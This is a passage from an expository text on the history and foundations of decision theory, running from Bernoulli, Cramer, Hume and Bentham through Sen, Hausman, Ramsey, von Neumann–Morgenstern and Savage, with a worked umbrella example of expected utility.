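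Bernoulli applies similar reasoning to insurance. Caius, a Petersburg merchant, is waiting for goods from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, so his average loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer should offer it only if he has at least 14,243. A poorer merchant and a richer insurer who agree about the danger can both gain from the contract because a ruble is worth more to one than to the other.

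The same reasoning implies that a fair game is a bad bargain. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on the toss of a coin, each exchanges a certain 100 ducats for a prospect worth $\sqrt{50 \times 150}$, or slightly less than 87. Bernoulli calls this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether".

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had already suggested this approach in a 1728 letter to Nicolas, writing that people with common sense value money by the use they can make of it. Cramer offered two ways to give the game a finite value. The first treats every sum above $2^{24}$ ducats (about 17 million) as no better than $2^{24}$, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. He didn't think this was quite right, because 100 million ducats do give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. The second assumes that satisfaction grows with the square root of money,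 which lowers the game's value to about 2.9 ducats.

Cramer's cap is cruder than Bernoulli's logarithm, but it is the only one of the three proposals that keeps expected utility finite whatever the prizes are. Suppose Peter pays so much that Paul's total fortune is $e^{2^n}$ ducats when heads first appears on toss $n$. The logarithm of this fortune is $2^n$ and its probability is $1/2^n$, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The mathematician Karl Menger made this point in 1934. For any utility scale without an upper limit, a similar game can be constructed with infinite expected utility.

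Nicolas had a different reservation. He accepted his cousin's method for a man judging his own prospects, but thought that a judge would need another to value a player's position fairly. Daniel had already given up this impartial standpoint at the start of his paper, and the modern theory also evaluates a gamble from the position of the agent who faces it. But Daniel gave no argument for averaging utilities rather than combining them with the probabilities in some other way. He laid this down as a fundamental rule and pointed out that its results agreed with experience.

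### Hume on reason and the passions

Bernoulli assumed that people want wealth and asked how much additional wealth is worth to them. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), asked whether reason can influence what people want. In a section on what influences the will, he argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what payment will settle a debt. Reasoning can show him what causes what, but this knowledge will not move him if he cares about neither the cause nor the effect.

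Hume also denies that reason can oppose a passion. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world can be true or false. The belief that it is raining can be false because it represents the weather, but a wish to stay dry does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable, in a loose sense, when it depends on a mistake. A person may want something that does not exist, or may choose means that cannot achieve the end. If someone leaves his umbrella at home because he misheard the forecast, we might call his wish to leave it unreasonable. Strictly, Hume says, only the judgement is unreasonable, and the wish goes away once the person sees his error. Without such a mistake, Hume holds, it is not contrary to reason to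 prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Hume adds that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer a good that one knows to be the lesser. He is not recommending selfishness or any other preference. He can call it monstrous to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, because he thinks that moral disapproval comes from feeling, but he denies that a man with this preference has reasoned badly. Hume accepts that people feel a struggle between reason and passion, but he explains it as a struggle between violent passions and calm ones, such as kindness to children, which people mistake for reason because they hardly feel them.

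Binmore credits Hume with first establishing what the framework of preferences and beliefs implies for rationality, and many economists agree. In *Rational Choice*, the economist Robert Sugden (1991) calls Hume's remarks the most famous statement of the instrumental view of rationality, but he finds two things in the modern theory that Hume does not provide. First, the theory is meant to determine what an agent should do given its desires and beliefs, except where it is indifferent. Hume nowhere shows that desires and beliefs always determine this. Second, the theory requires preferences to be consistent, which rules out circular ones. For Hume, circular preferences are just feelings, and they are contrary to reason only if they rest on a false belief.

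Sugden later went further in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* (2021), arguing that Hume explicitly rejects the idea that there can be a theory of rational choice. The psychology in the *Treatise* describes how one mental state brings about another by association. Pride, for example, arises when someone thinks well of a thing connected with himself. In the modern theory, an agent consults a stock of settled preferences when making a choice, but Hume says that the mind cannot hold steady on a single idea for any considerable time. He also calls passions, volitions and actions "original facts and realities", which cannot be true or false and so cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

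The philosopher Elijah Millgram raised a related doubt in a 1995 paper, *Was Hume a Humean?* The view now called Humean holds that practical reasoning consists in finding means to one's ends. Millgram thinks Hume himself thought there was no such thing as practical reasoning.

The disagreement is about how Hume would judge a person who wants above all to stay dry, correctly believes that only his umbrella will keep him dry, and leaves it behind. A decision theorist calls this irrational. Hume has no grounds to criticise it, because it involves no false belief. If the man had misjudged the weather, Hume would fault the judgement, and he says that calling the action itself unreasonable is only a "figurative and improper way of speaking". On this point the text supports Sugden and Millgram. Hume supports Binmore's claim that reason does not set an agent's goals, but he offers no principle of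 choice. In his account reason supplies beliefs, much as it does in Hobbes's.

Hume does not always keep to this position. Sugden points out that, in his theory of justice, Hume describes people who prefer a larger, later benefit while both options are distant, but switch to a smaller one when it comes close. Hume treats the far-sighted preference as the true one and the switch as an error, and he gives government the task of helping people resist it. Some behavioural economists now take a similar view. Sugden thinks Hume's own account of the mind does not justify this view, because the later desire is as much a psychological fact as the earlier one. He adds that the basic logic of Hume's theory of justice does not depend on it.

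Sugden's 1991 survey also describes a way to derive consistent preferences without assuming that reason requires them. This approach assumes, as a matter of psychology, that all pleasures and pains are amounts of a single thing and that people always want as much of it as possible. Their preferences will then be consistent for the same reason that lengths are. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. The economist William Stanley Jevons took this approach in 1871. Jeremy Bentham had already made the idea that pleasure is a quantity familiar.

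### Bentham's calculus

Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, begins *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He says that these two feelings both determine what people will do and show what they ought to do, whereas modern writers separate the descriptive use of decision theory from the normative one.

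In his fourth chapter, Bentham explains how to measure pleasures and pains. For a single person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an action, one must also consider whether the feeling is likely to lead to more of the same kind, which Bentham calls fecundity, and whether it is likely to lead to the opposite kind, which makes it less pure. Where several people are involved, one also counts how many are affected. Bentham sums the pleasures and the pains separately for each person, then does the same across everyone concerned. He did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought people should keep it in mind.

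Suppose an outing has a 0.6 chance of giving two hours of pleasure at intensity 5 and is certain to cause an hour of discomfort at intensity 3. Multiplying the figures gives $5 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 6$ for the pleasure and 3 for the discomfort, so the outing is worth it. This is close to an expected utility, but Bentham lists certainty alongside intensity and duration as something that makes a pleasure more valuable, whereas Bernoulli keeps the probability of a ship's arrival separate from the value of its cargo.

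Bernoulli had measured the utility of wealth, and Bentham extended measurement to every motive a person could have. In principle, this let him answer Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The destruction would cause far more pain than the scratch, so anyone who prefers it has miscalculated. But this answer works only if each person's calculation includes other people's pain, and Bentham includes it because he is telling legislators and moralists what they should aim at. A man who cares nothing for the rest of the world could calculate his own pleasures and pains correctly and still prefer its destruction to a scratch.

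The intensities of 5 and 3 in the example are invented, and Bentham had no way to measure real ones. Blume and Easley say that he regarded utility as a physical measure of pain and pleasure, but he described no instrument for measuring it and no test of whether one person's 5 matches another's. Even his follower John Stuart Mill rejected a measure based on pleasure alone, and by the 1930s most economists had concluded that they could explain what people buy using only a ranking.

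## What makes an action feasible?

The umbrella example specified the agent's two actions. It is often harder to say what an agent can do, because "can" has at least three meanings. The agent is physically able to take the umbrella if it is in the house and within reach. Whether the agent believes it can take the umbrella depends on where it thinks the umbrella is. And an agent that knows it could pick up the umbrella may still be unable to bring itself to carry it, perhaps because the umbrella is bright pink and the agent always gets too embarrassed to take it outside.

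Binmore's definition of the feasible set most naturally refers to physical ability, while Hobbes's account of deliberation relies on belief.

### Constraints and beliefs

Economists usually explain feasibility in terms of constraints. A shopper who likes bread best will buy a banana if the shop has run out of bread or the bread costs too much. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, also gives beliefs a role in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. In his account, constraints determine what the agent can do, but the agent chooses whatever it ranks highest among the actions it believes are feasible.

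Suppose a neighbour borrowed the umbrella last week and put it back in the cupboard this morning without telling the agent. An agent that knew where the umbrella was would take it, because taking it scores 7.4 and leaving it scores 7.0. This agent thinks it has only one option, so it goes out without the umbrella. Its preferences, its credence in rain and its choice principle are the same as before. An observer who knows the umbrella is in the cupboard might wrongly conclude that the agent expects dry weather or hates carrying things. Hausman uses cases like this to argue that preferring one thing to another cannot simply mean choosing it when it is available.

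Often we can avoid the problem by describing the action more modestly. The agent is certainly able to look in the cupboard and take the umbrella if it is there. Let $r$ be its credence that the umbrella is there, and let looking cost 0.2 units of utility. If the umbrella's whereabouts have nothing to do with the weather, looking has an expected utility of

$$7.4r + 7.0(1 - r) - 0.2 = 6.8 + 0.4r$$

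which is more than 7.0 if $r$ is above 0.5. This is Savage's method with the omelet again, applied now to a doubt about what belongs in $A$.

The same redescription works for Hausman's own example. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, not knowing that she has drunk a potion that imitates death. Hausman says Romeo chooses death from a set of alternatives that includes eloping with Juliet. But Romeo knows that he could wait beside her for an hour. On this description, he knows his options but is mistaken about what waiting would lead to. The method does not help when an option has never occurred to the agent, because the agent then has no credence to attach to it.

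### Taking options away

So far the feasible set has been fixed. To study what happens when it changes, economists use a choice function $c$, which maps each feasible set $A$ to a subset $c(A)$ containing the options the agent would be willing to choose. Blume and Easley require $c(A)$ to have at least one member, and it has more than one if several options tie for best. A shopper's choice function, for example, gives the goods the shopper would buy at each combination of prices and income.

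One common requirement on choice functions is contraction consistency, which Sen calls condition α. An option chosen from a large set must still be chosen when we remove options that were not chosen. In symbols, for any smaller set $A'$ contained in $A$,

$$\text{if } x \in c(A) \text{ and } x \in A', \text{ then } x \in c(A').$$

An agent that maximises a fixed utility always meets this condition, because if no option in the large set has higher utility than $x$, no option in the smaller set does either.

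Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes someone at a dinner table who would like an apple but is too polite to take the last one. If the basket holds a single apple, the guest takes nothing. If it holds two, the guest takes one. Let $x$ be taking nothing, $y$ be taking the first apple and $z$ be taking the other. Then

$$c(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\} \quad \text{but} \quad c(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}.$$

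The guest chooses $y$ from the larger set but rejects it when $z$ is no longer available, which violates contraction consistency. Yet nothing is wrong with the guest's reasoning. Sen concludes that the idea of a purely internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

The usual reply is that we have described the consequences badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two differ for a polite guest, so they should not share the label $y$. With separate labels, the option the guest rejects is not in the larger set, so there is no violation.

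But the same method will remove any violation. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If "$x$ when the alternative is $y$" and "$x$ when the alternative is $z$" count as different things, Jack's preferences are no longer circular. A condition that nobody can violate cannot guide choice. The philosopher John Broome therefore proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule would presumably allow the guest's description but not Jack's, unless Jack can explain why the alternative matters. However, Hausman points out that determining which preferences are rational requires a substantive theory of rationality, which the model was supposed to do without.

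Redescription also makes the feasible set part of the consequences. Blume and Easley say economists usually assume that what an agent desires does not depend on the feasible set or the context of choice. A fox who decides that grapes are sour because he cannot reach them violates this assumption. The polite guest satisfies it only because describing the apple as "the last apple" includes information about what else was in the basket. The description may also need to include who does the choosing. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that preferences can depend on this, and the guest might happily eat the last apple if the host handed it over.

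In other cases the list of options changes the agent's beliefs. Luce and Raiffa imagined a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs, which the diner takes as a sign of a skilled kitchen. Suppose steak has a utility of 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one, and chicken has a utility of 6 from either. If the diner's credence that the kitchen is good is 0.5, steak has an expected utility of 5, so the diner orders chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that credence to 0.9, steak's expected utility rises to 9, so the diner orders steak. The diner maximises expected utility both times but violates contraction consistency over dishes. Contraction consistency is reasonable only when the agent learns nothing about the remaining options from the removal of one.

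### Professor Procrastinate

The third meaning of "can", what an agent can bring itself to do, is at the centre of a debate in moral philosophy. Holly Smith published the debate's standard example in 1978, under the name Holly Goldman, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it well known in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate job. If she accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but she would not write it if she accepted.

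Possibilists say that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better than if she accepted. The two sides disagree about which of the things she can do count as options when we judge her choice, though they may agree about what she can do.

| | Accept or decline? | Which whole plan? |
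|---|---|---|
| Possibilists | accept | accept and write |
| Smith's actualism of 1976 | decline | decline |
| Jackson and Pargetter | decline | accept and write |

Jackson and Pargetter's answers look contradictory, since she cannot both decline and accept. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that she can still do everything she ought to do. She ought to decline only because she would not write if she accepted. If she did accept and write, she would have had no obligation to decline. Their answers therefore require them to give up the plausible principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

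They get both answers by comparing different sets of options. They judge a single action by comparing it with what the agent would do instead, and they judge what she should do over a period by comparing all the fully specified courses of action open to her. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post that sides with them on how to evaluate an option, argues that the choice of set matters little, because once we know that accepting and writing is best, declining is second and accepting without writing is worst, we only have to decide how to interpret the English question "Ought I to do this?"

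Possibilists object that actualism releases people from duties because of their own vices. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help merely because she is disposed to neglect it. Similarly, if a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Possibilism also faces an objection, which gets stronger as the stakes rise. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept the review however terrible the results of leaving it unwritten, even though accepting would bring those results about.

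A friend who knew her habits would surely advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. But this answer is less convincing when nobody else's interests are involved. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would not board the plane even if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket just because she could board. Possibilists can say that she should buy it and fly, but that if she is not going to fly, she should keep her money.

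The umbrella model can represent either side, depending on where we put the later choice. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. If "accept and write" is a plan in $A$, she should choose it. If we instead put her later conduct among the states in $B$, let $q$ be her credence that she would write if she accepted. Accepting then has an expected value of $10q$, so she should accept only if $q$ is above 0.5. In the philosophers' example, $q$ is zero.

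Smith's 1978 paper offers a way to decide which treatment is right. It defines an agent as able now to do something later if she would do it later provided that she wanted to now. If Procrastinate would write the review after resolving today to write it, and the only obstacle is that she means to break her promise, then the whole plan is within her power today, and she should accept and write. If any resolution she makes today will be gone by the weekend, then no decision today will produce the review, and she should decline. This seems the right test for a model of choice, because an option that no present decision can secure is not much use to someone deciding now. Possibilists object that the test still excuses her too easily if her resolutions fail through her own faults.

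### Ulysses and the mast

Someone who expects a resolution to fail can sometimes act in advance to prevent the failure. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. The social theorist Jon Elster made this his central example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster thinks a perfectly rational man would not need the ropes, but he does not consider Ulysses simply irrational, because Ulysses achieves indirectly what such a man would achieve directly.

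Ulysses chooses to have fewer options. In a one-step model this can never help. If $A'$ is a smaller set contained in $A$, then

$$\max_{a \in A'} EU(a) \le \max_{a \in A} EU(a),$$

since the agent can always ignore options that it does not want. Give hearing the song and sailing home untied a value of 10, hearing it from the mast 9, because the ropes hurt, and dying on the Sirens' island 0. If all three are in $A$, Ulysses should listen untied and sail home, and the ropes are a waste of effort.

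A decision tree sets out choices in order, with a branch for each option at each choice. Ulysses first decides whether the crew should tie him up. If they don't, he will later choose between sailing on and steering for the island, and by then the song will have made him prefer the island. Working backwards from that later choice, he sees that staying untied leads to 0 and being tied up leads to 9. We could get the same answer in one step by deleting "listen untied and sail home" from $A$. But the reason for deleting it is that Ulysses's preferences will change before he makes the later choice, and a one-step model can't show this because it has only one ranking and one moment of choice.

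*Rational choice*, an essay that shares its title with Sugden's survey, gives a more ordinary example. A guest at a party thinks one glass of wine is best, but always takes the larger amount when choosing between just two. The host offers a first glass and then, to anyone who accepts, a second. The guest can end up with no wine or two glasses, but never one. If the host offers beforehand to limit the guest to a single glass, a guest with foresight will agree, even though this makes no new outcome available.

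The guest violates contraction consistency, choosing one glass from the set of none, one and two, but not from the set of one and two. The essay, though, counts the guest's choices as irrational because they can lead to an outcome that the guest would have rejected if all the outcomes had been on offer at the start. Someone can violate contraction consistency without this happening. For example, a person might accept any fruit from a bowl of apples, bananas and cherries, but insist on a banana once the cherries have gone. This is odd, but no sequence of choices from the full bowl can leave that person with a fruit they would have refused at the start.

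Professor Procrastinate could also bind herself by accepting and giving the student a large cheque to cash if the review doesn't arrive. She would still be physically able to write nothing. But if losing the money matters enough to her, she will write the review, so she can now choose a plan she couldn't rely on before: to accept and then write it.

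## How are preferences and beliefs turned into numbers?

The umbrella example assumed utilities of 10, 8, 6 and 0 and a credence of 0.3 in rain. Such numbers aren't given for real agents, and Bentham had no way to measure them. Most later economists and philosophers started with what an agent prefers or chooses and asked which numbers would fit.

### Ranking without measuring

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that a ranking of the goods on offer is enough to explain what people buy. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, credits John Hicks and Roy Allen with removing measurable utility from the theory of demand in 1934.

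Write $x \succsim y$ when the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ or is indifferent between them. This relation is a ranking if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for all $x$ and $y$, either $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$.

Hausman imagines a shopper, Jill, who lists her options on lined paper. She writes the options she prefers on higher lines and puts options on the same line if she is indifferent between them. Every option has a place on the page because her preferences are complete, and no option needs two places because they are transitive. She can then number the lines however she likes, provided that higher lines get higher numbers. These numbers form an ordinal utility function $u$, for which $u(x) \ge u(y)$ exactly when $x \succsim y$. If the number of options is finite, such a function exists if and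 only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

When the set of options is infinite, a ranking must meet a further condition to be represented by a utility function. Hausman's example is Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function fits it. Each level of efficiency would need a separate interval of numbers for its slower and faster cars, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals.

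An ordinal utility represents only a ranking, so the four consequences in the umbrella problem could be numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 10, 8, 6 and 0. With the original numbers, taking the umbrella has the higher average, but with the new ones, leaving it averages 3.1 and taking it only 2.7. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless, because the ranking doesn't determine which set of numbers to use.

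Completeness is more doubtful than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* asks whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually makes. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its ranking without breaking any of the other rules.

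### Samuelson's test

The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to remove subjective preferences from economics. In 1938 he proposed to start from choices and ask whether they were consistent. Under his condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that chooses $x$ when $y$ is also available will choose $y$ from another set containing both only if it would also be willing to choose $x$ there.

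We can now define a relation using only choices. Say that $x\,R\,y$ if the agent is willing to choose $x$ from some set that also contains $y$. If the agent can face any finite set of options and always chooses something, then the weak axiom guarantees that $R$ is a ranking:

- $R$ is complete, because when the agent faces just $x$ and $y$ it must choose at least one of them.
- $R$ is transitive. Suppose $x\,R\,y$ and $y\,R\,z$, and let the agent choose from all three. If it is willing to choose $z$, the weak axiom says that it is also willing to choose $y$. If it is willing to choose $y$, it is also willing to choose $x$. So whatever it chooses, it is willing to choose $x$, and therefore $x\,R\,z$.

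The agent's choices from any set are then the options that $R$ ranks highest. A revealed preference is one that we attribute to an agent from its choices alone. Sen's polite guest, who won't take the last apple, fails the test.

Hammond reports that Samuelson's original version had problems with three or more goods, which Hendrik Houthakker helped to resolve in 1950 with a stronger axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat devised a way to test whether a finite record of purchases fits any ranking. Hammond thinks these advances had a drawback, because they reduced rationality to consistency. A person who consistently chose whatever was worst for them would pass all of these tests.

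### A scale made of lotteries

To measure the gaps between consequences, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Give the best consequence of the umbrella problem, a dry walk without the umbrella, a utility of 10, and give the worst, a soaking, a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary. Now offer the agent a choice between a rainy walk under an umbrella, for certain, and a lottery that gives the best consequence with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. When $p$ is close to 1 the agent chooses the lottery, and when $p$ is close to 0 it refuses. If it is indifferent at $p = 0.6$, the utility of the rainy walk is

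$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

If an agent is indifferent between a dry walk with a useless umbrella and an 80% chance of the best consequence, it assigns the walk a utility of 8.

This calculation relies on the assumption that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes' utilities, which Bernoulli had also made without argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from axioms about preferences between lotteries: completeness, transitivity and two further conditions. Let $px + (1-p)z$ be the lottery that gives $x$ with probability $p$ and $z$ otherwise, and let $\sim$ mean indifference.

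- Continuity: if $x \succsim y \succsim z$, there is some probability $p$ for which $y \sim px + (1-p)z$.
- Independence: for any $z$ and any $p$ above zero, $x \succsim y$ exactly when $px + (1-p)z \succsim py + (1-p)z$.

Continuity means that however bad a consequence is, the agent would accept a small enough chance of it in return for a small improvement. Independence means that when two lotteries offer the same chance of the same prize, the agent can ignore that prize when comparing them. Whether reason requires anyone to obey these axioms is a separate question. The theory also treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chance of each final prize. Hausman questions this assumption, since someone who enjoys gambling might reasonably prefer several draws to one.

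The umbrella problem shows how the averaging follows. Suppose the chance of rain is known to be 0.3. Then taking the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.3 chance of a rainy walk under it and a 0.7 chance of a dry walk with it. By independence, we can replace each of these walks with the lottery that the agent finds equally good. The rainy walk becomes a 0.6 chance of the best consequence, and the dry walk becomes a 0.8 chance of it. Taking the umbrella is therefore as good as a lottery that gives the best consequence with probability

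$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

and the worst consequence otherwise. Leaving the umbrella already has only these two prizes, and it gives the best with probability 0.7. Independence also implies that the agent prefers the larger chance of the better prize, so it takes the umbrella. The expected utilities of 7.4 and 7.0 are just these two chances multiplied by ten.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Another function $u'$ represents the same preferences if and only if $u' = au + b$, where $a$ is positive. A theorem like this, which shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, is called a representation theorem.

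The theorem does not make it possible to add up utilities across people, as Bentham planned to do. Two people can give the same answers to every question about lotteries even if one dreads a soaking and loves a dry walk, while the other finds a soaking slightly annoying and a dry walk slightly pleasant. Both get utilities of 0, 6, 8 and 10, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary.

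### Ramsey's bets

Nobody tells the agent the true chance of rain, so a lottery with known probabilities is not enough. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already addressed this problem in a 1926 essay, "Truth and Probability". He thought the strength of a belief depends on how far we would act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because we have almost no feeling about the things we take for granted.

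Actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, so an agent that turns down a bet on rain may not think rain is unlikely. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs Ramsey's method for separating the two. The method starts with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition, which is one the agent does not care about being true or false. A typical example is that a coin will land heads.

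Suppose the agent prefers coffee to tea, but is indifferent between these two offers:

- coffee if the coin lands heads, tea if it lands tails
- tea if the coin lands heads, coffee if it lands tails

If $h$ is its credence in heads, then

$$h\,u(\text{coffee}) + (1-h)\,u(\text{tea}) = h\,u(\text{tea}) + (1-h)\,u(\text{coffee}),$$

which simplifies to $(2h-1)(u(\text{coffee}) - u(\text{tea})) = 0$. Since the agent prefers coffee, the second factor is not zero, so $h = 0.5$. We have found a credence without knowing how much the agent prefers coffee.

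Ramsey could now use the coin to measure utilities. An agent prefers "$w$ if heads, $z$ if tails" to "$x$ if heads, $y$ if tails" exactly when $u(w) + u(z)$ is greater than $u(x) + u(y)$, or equivalently when the difference $u(w) - u(x)$ is greater than the difference $u(y) - u(z)$. For example, if the umbrella agent is indifferent between a certain prize and a coin toss between prizes worth 10 and 6, the certain prize must be worth 8, halfway between them. By finding halfway points repeatedly, Ramsey could make a scale as fine as he liked.

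With the scale in place, he could measure the agent's credence in anything else. Let a bet pay $x$ if it rains and $y$ if it does not, and let $s$ be a certain prize that the agent likes exactly as much as the bet. Then the credence in rain is

$$p = \frac{u(s) - u(y)}{u(x) - u(y)}.$$

If a bet's prizes are worth 8 and 2 and the agent would exchange the bet for a certain prize worth 3.8, its credence that it will win the larger prize is $1.8/6 = 0.3$. Hobbes had tied the strength of a belief to the odds at which a man may bet. Ramsey's prizes are measured in utility, so the result does not depend on how rich the bettor is or how much he wants money.

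Ramsey assumed that people choose the actions with the best expected consequences. He knew this was only approximately true, but, as Bradley stresses, he needed the assumption to measure belief and wasn't trying to prove it. He sketched a representation theorem but gave no full proof, which he said would be "like working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley shows that the sketch relies on the German mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement. Given a consistent way to compare differences, Hölder's results give a scale on which only the zero and unit are arbitrary.

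### Savage's acts

Savage's 1954 theory derives both credences and utilities from a single ranking of acts, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's starts from known probabilities. Savage's theory has been much more influential than Ramsey's. Savage intended it only for problems small enough for the agent to think through beforehand.

He defined comparative belief in terms of preference. Suppose the agent can stake the same prize either on rain or on a particular team winning its match. If it prefers to stake the prize on rain, it considers rain more likely. A draw from a thousand tickets can turn this comparison into a number, provided that the agent does not care which ticket it holds. If it would rather stake the prize on rain than on 299 tickets, but would rather stake it on 301 tickets than on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.299 and 0.301. More tickets would give a more precise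 answer.

Savage needed several conditions on preferences for these comparisons to yield a probability. The most famous is the sure-thing principle. In *The sure-thing principle*, Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the result of the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. This reasoning assumes that buying the property does not affect the election.

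Savage's formal version is about four acts, each with one consequence if an event $E$ happens and another if it doesn't:

| Act | $E$ happens | $E$ does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $x$ | $z$ |
| $g$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| $f'$ | $x$ | $w$ |
| $g'$ | $y$ | $w$ |

If the agent prefers $g$ to $f$, it must also prefer $g'$ to $f'$. Within each pair, the acts have the same consequence if $E$ does not happen, so the agent should compare them only by their consequences if $E$ happens. This requirement plays the same role as the independence axiom, and it lets us evaluate an act one state at a time and add up the results.

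The agent must also rank consequences the same way in every state it thinks possible. If it prefers coffee to tea, it must still prefer coffee supposing that it rains. Which of two events it would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage also required that the agent's ranking of acts be complete and transitive, that it prefer at least one act to another, and that the set of states be divisible into events as improbable as we like, such as the possible outcomes of a long series of coin tosses.

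Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, for some probability function $p$ and utility function $u$. The preferences determine $p$ uniquely, and they determine $u$ except for its zero and unit. Savage derived the probabilities first, then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain the utilities.

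The conditions do not require the credences to be accurate. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagines a woman who bets at roulette because she feels lucky. Her bets may reveal credences very different from the wheel's actual frequencies, but if the bets are consistent, they do not violate Savage's theory.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

In Savage's formula, a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without this requirement, an agent's choices no longer determine its credences. Suppose we halve the utilities of both rainy consequences in the umbrella problem and double the weight of rain, so that the weights of rain and dry weather change from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.7. Dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives a credence of 6/13, or about 0.46, in rain and 7/13 in dry weather. The ranking of the actions does not change, so the agent's choices are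 consistent with either set of credences.

| | Credence in rain | Take: rain, dry | Leave: rain, dry | Expected utility of taking | Expected utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 6, 8 | 0, 10 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Revised | 6/13 | 3, 8 | 0, 10 | 74/13 ≈ 5.69 | 70/13 ≈ 5.38 |

The agent takes the umbrella either way. The same is true of every other choice it could face. Let an act have a consequence worth $r$ in rain and one worth $d$ in dry weather on the original scale. On the revised scale its expected utility is

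$$\frac{6}{13} \times \frac{r}{2} + \frac{7}{13} \times d = \frac{10}{13}\,(0.3r + 0.7d),$$

which is the original expected utility multiplied by 10/13. Since every act's score shrinks by the same factor, no two acts change places.

There is nothing special about halving. If we divide the utilities in rain by any positive number $k$ and multiply the relative weight of rain by $k$, the agent's choices stay the same and its credence in rain becomes

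$$\frac{0.3k}{0.3k + 0.7}.$$

By choosing $k$, we can produce any credence strictly between 0 and 1. With $k = 21$, for instance, the agent is 90% sure of rain but cares only a twenty-first as much about what happens if it rains.

Savage's tickets do not help. Suppose the agent really has a credence of 6/13 and values every prize half as much in rain. Staking a prize worth 1 in dry weather on rain has an expected utility of $6/13 \times 1/2 = 3/13$. Staking it on three tickets in ten, drawn regardless of the weather, gives

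$$\frac{3}{10}\left(\frac{6}{13} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{13} \times 1\right) = \frac{3}{13}.$$

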